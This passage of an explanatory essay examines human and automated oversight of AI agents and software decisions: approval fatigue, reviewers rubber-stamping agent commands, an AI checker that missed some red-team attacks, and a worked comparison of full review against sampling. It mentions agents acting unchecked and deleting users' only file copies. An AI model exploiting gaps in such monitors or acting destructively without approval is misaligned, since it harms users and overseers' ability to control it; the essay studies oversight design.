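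Some users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, approving a command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company could therefore be wrong to give an agent more freedom because its staff always click "approve".

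People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of these rejections may be about preferences rather than safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar shift from approving each step to reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep the remaining reviews from becoming a formality, such as rotating reviewers and ensuring that they don't benefit from approval.

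If software takes over the approvals, someone has to test that software, though this is more manageable than reading every command it approves. Naito argues that an unverified AI checker merely certifies work that no one has reviewed. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its checker, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

### Does this abandon the individual case?

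All these controls leave most files unread, so a person may receive a wrong decision that no one reviewed. The usual reply is that a hurried check would not have protected that person anyway. The signal detection model shows when this is true.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers have 25,000 seconds in total.

| How reviewers spend the time | Wrong recommendations caught |
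|---|---|
| 25 seconds on each of the 1,000 cases | 16 |
| 100 seconds on each of 250 random cases | 11 |
| 100 seconds on each of 250 cases that include half of the errors | 23 |

Here the hurried check protects some people, and longer reviews of random cases would protect fewer. Selective referral is better only if the quarter of cases it selects contains more than about 35% of the errors. With 4 seconds per case, however, reviewing everything catches almost no errors, while spending the same total time on 40 random cases would catch about two. A bank that wants to replace a brief check of every case should therefore first use seeded cases to test whether its software refers enough of the errors.

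How much human review to keep also depends on which mistakes do the most harm. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team in which alerts that no analyst reviews trigger action automatically. When the team has enough analysts to review every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model's analysts dismiss one real attack in ten. If payment review works the same way, dropping it would mainly hurt honest customers whose payments the software blocks by mistake.

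An applicant who is refused a loan can ask for a review and still get the money, so part of the protection can come after the decision. A later review may do nothing for someone whose savings have gone to a fraudster, or whose only copy of a file has been deleted by an agent. In those cases the objection is strongest against sampling and weakest against holds and hard limits, which can stop the harm before it happens.
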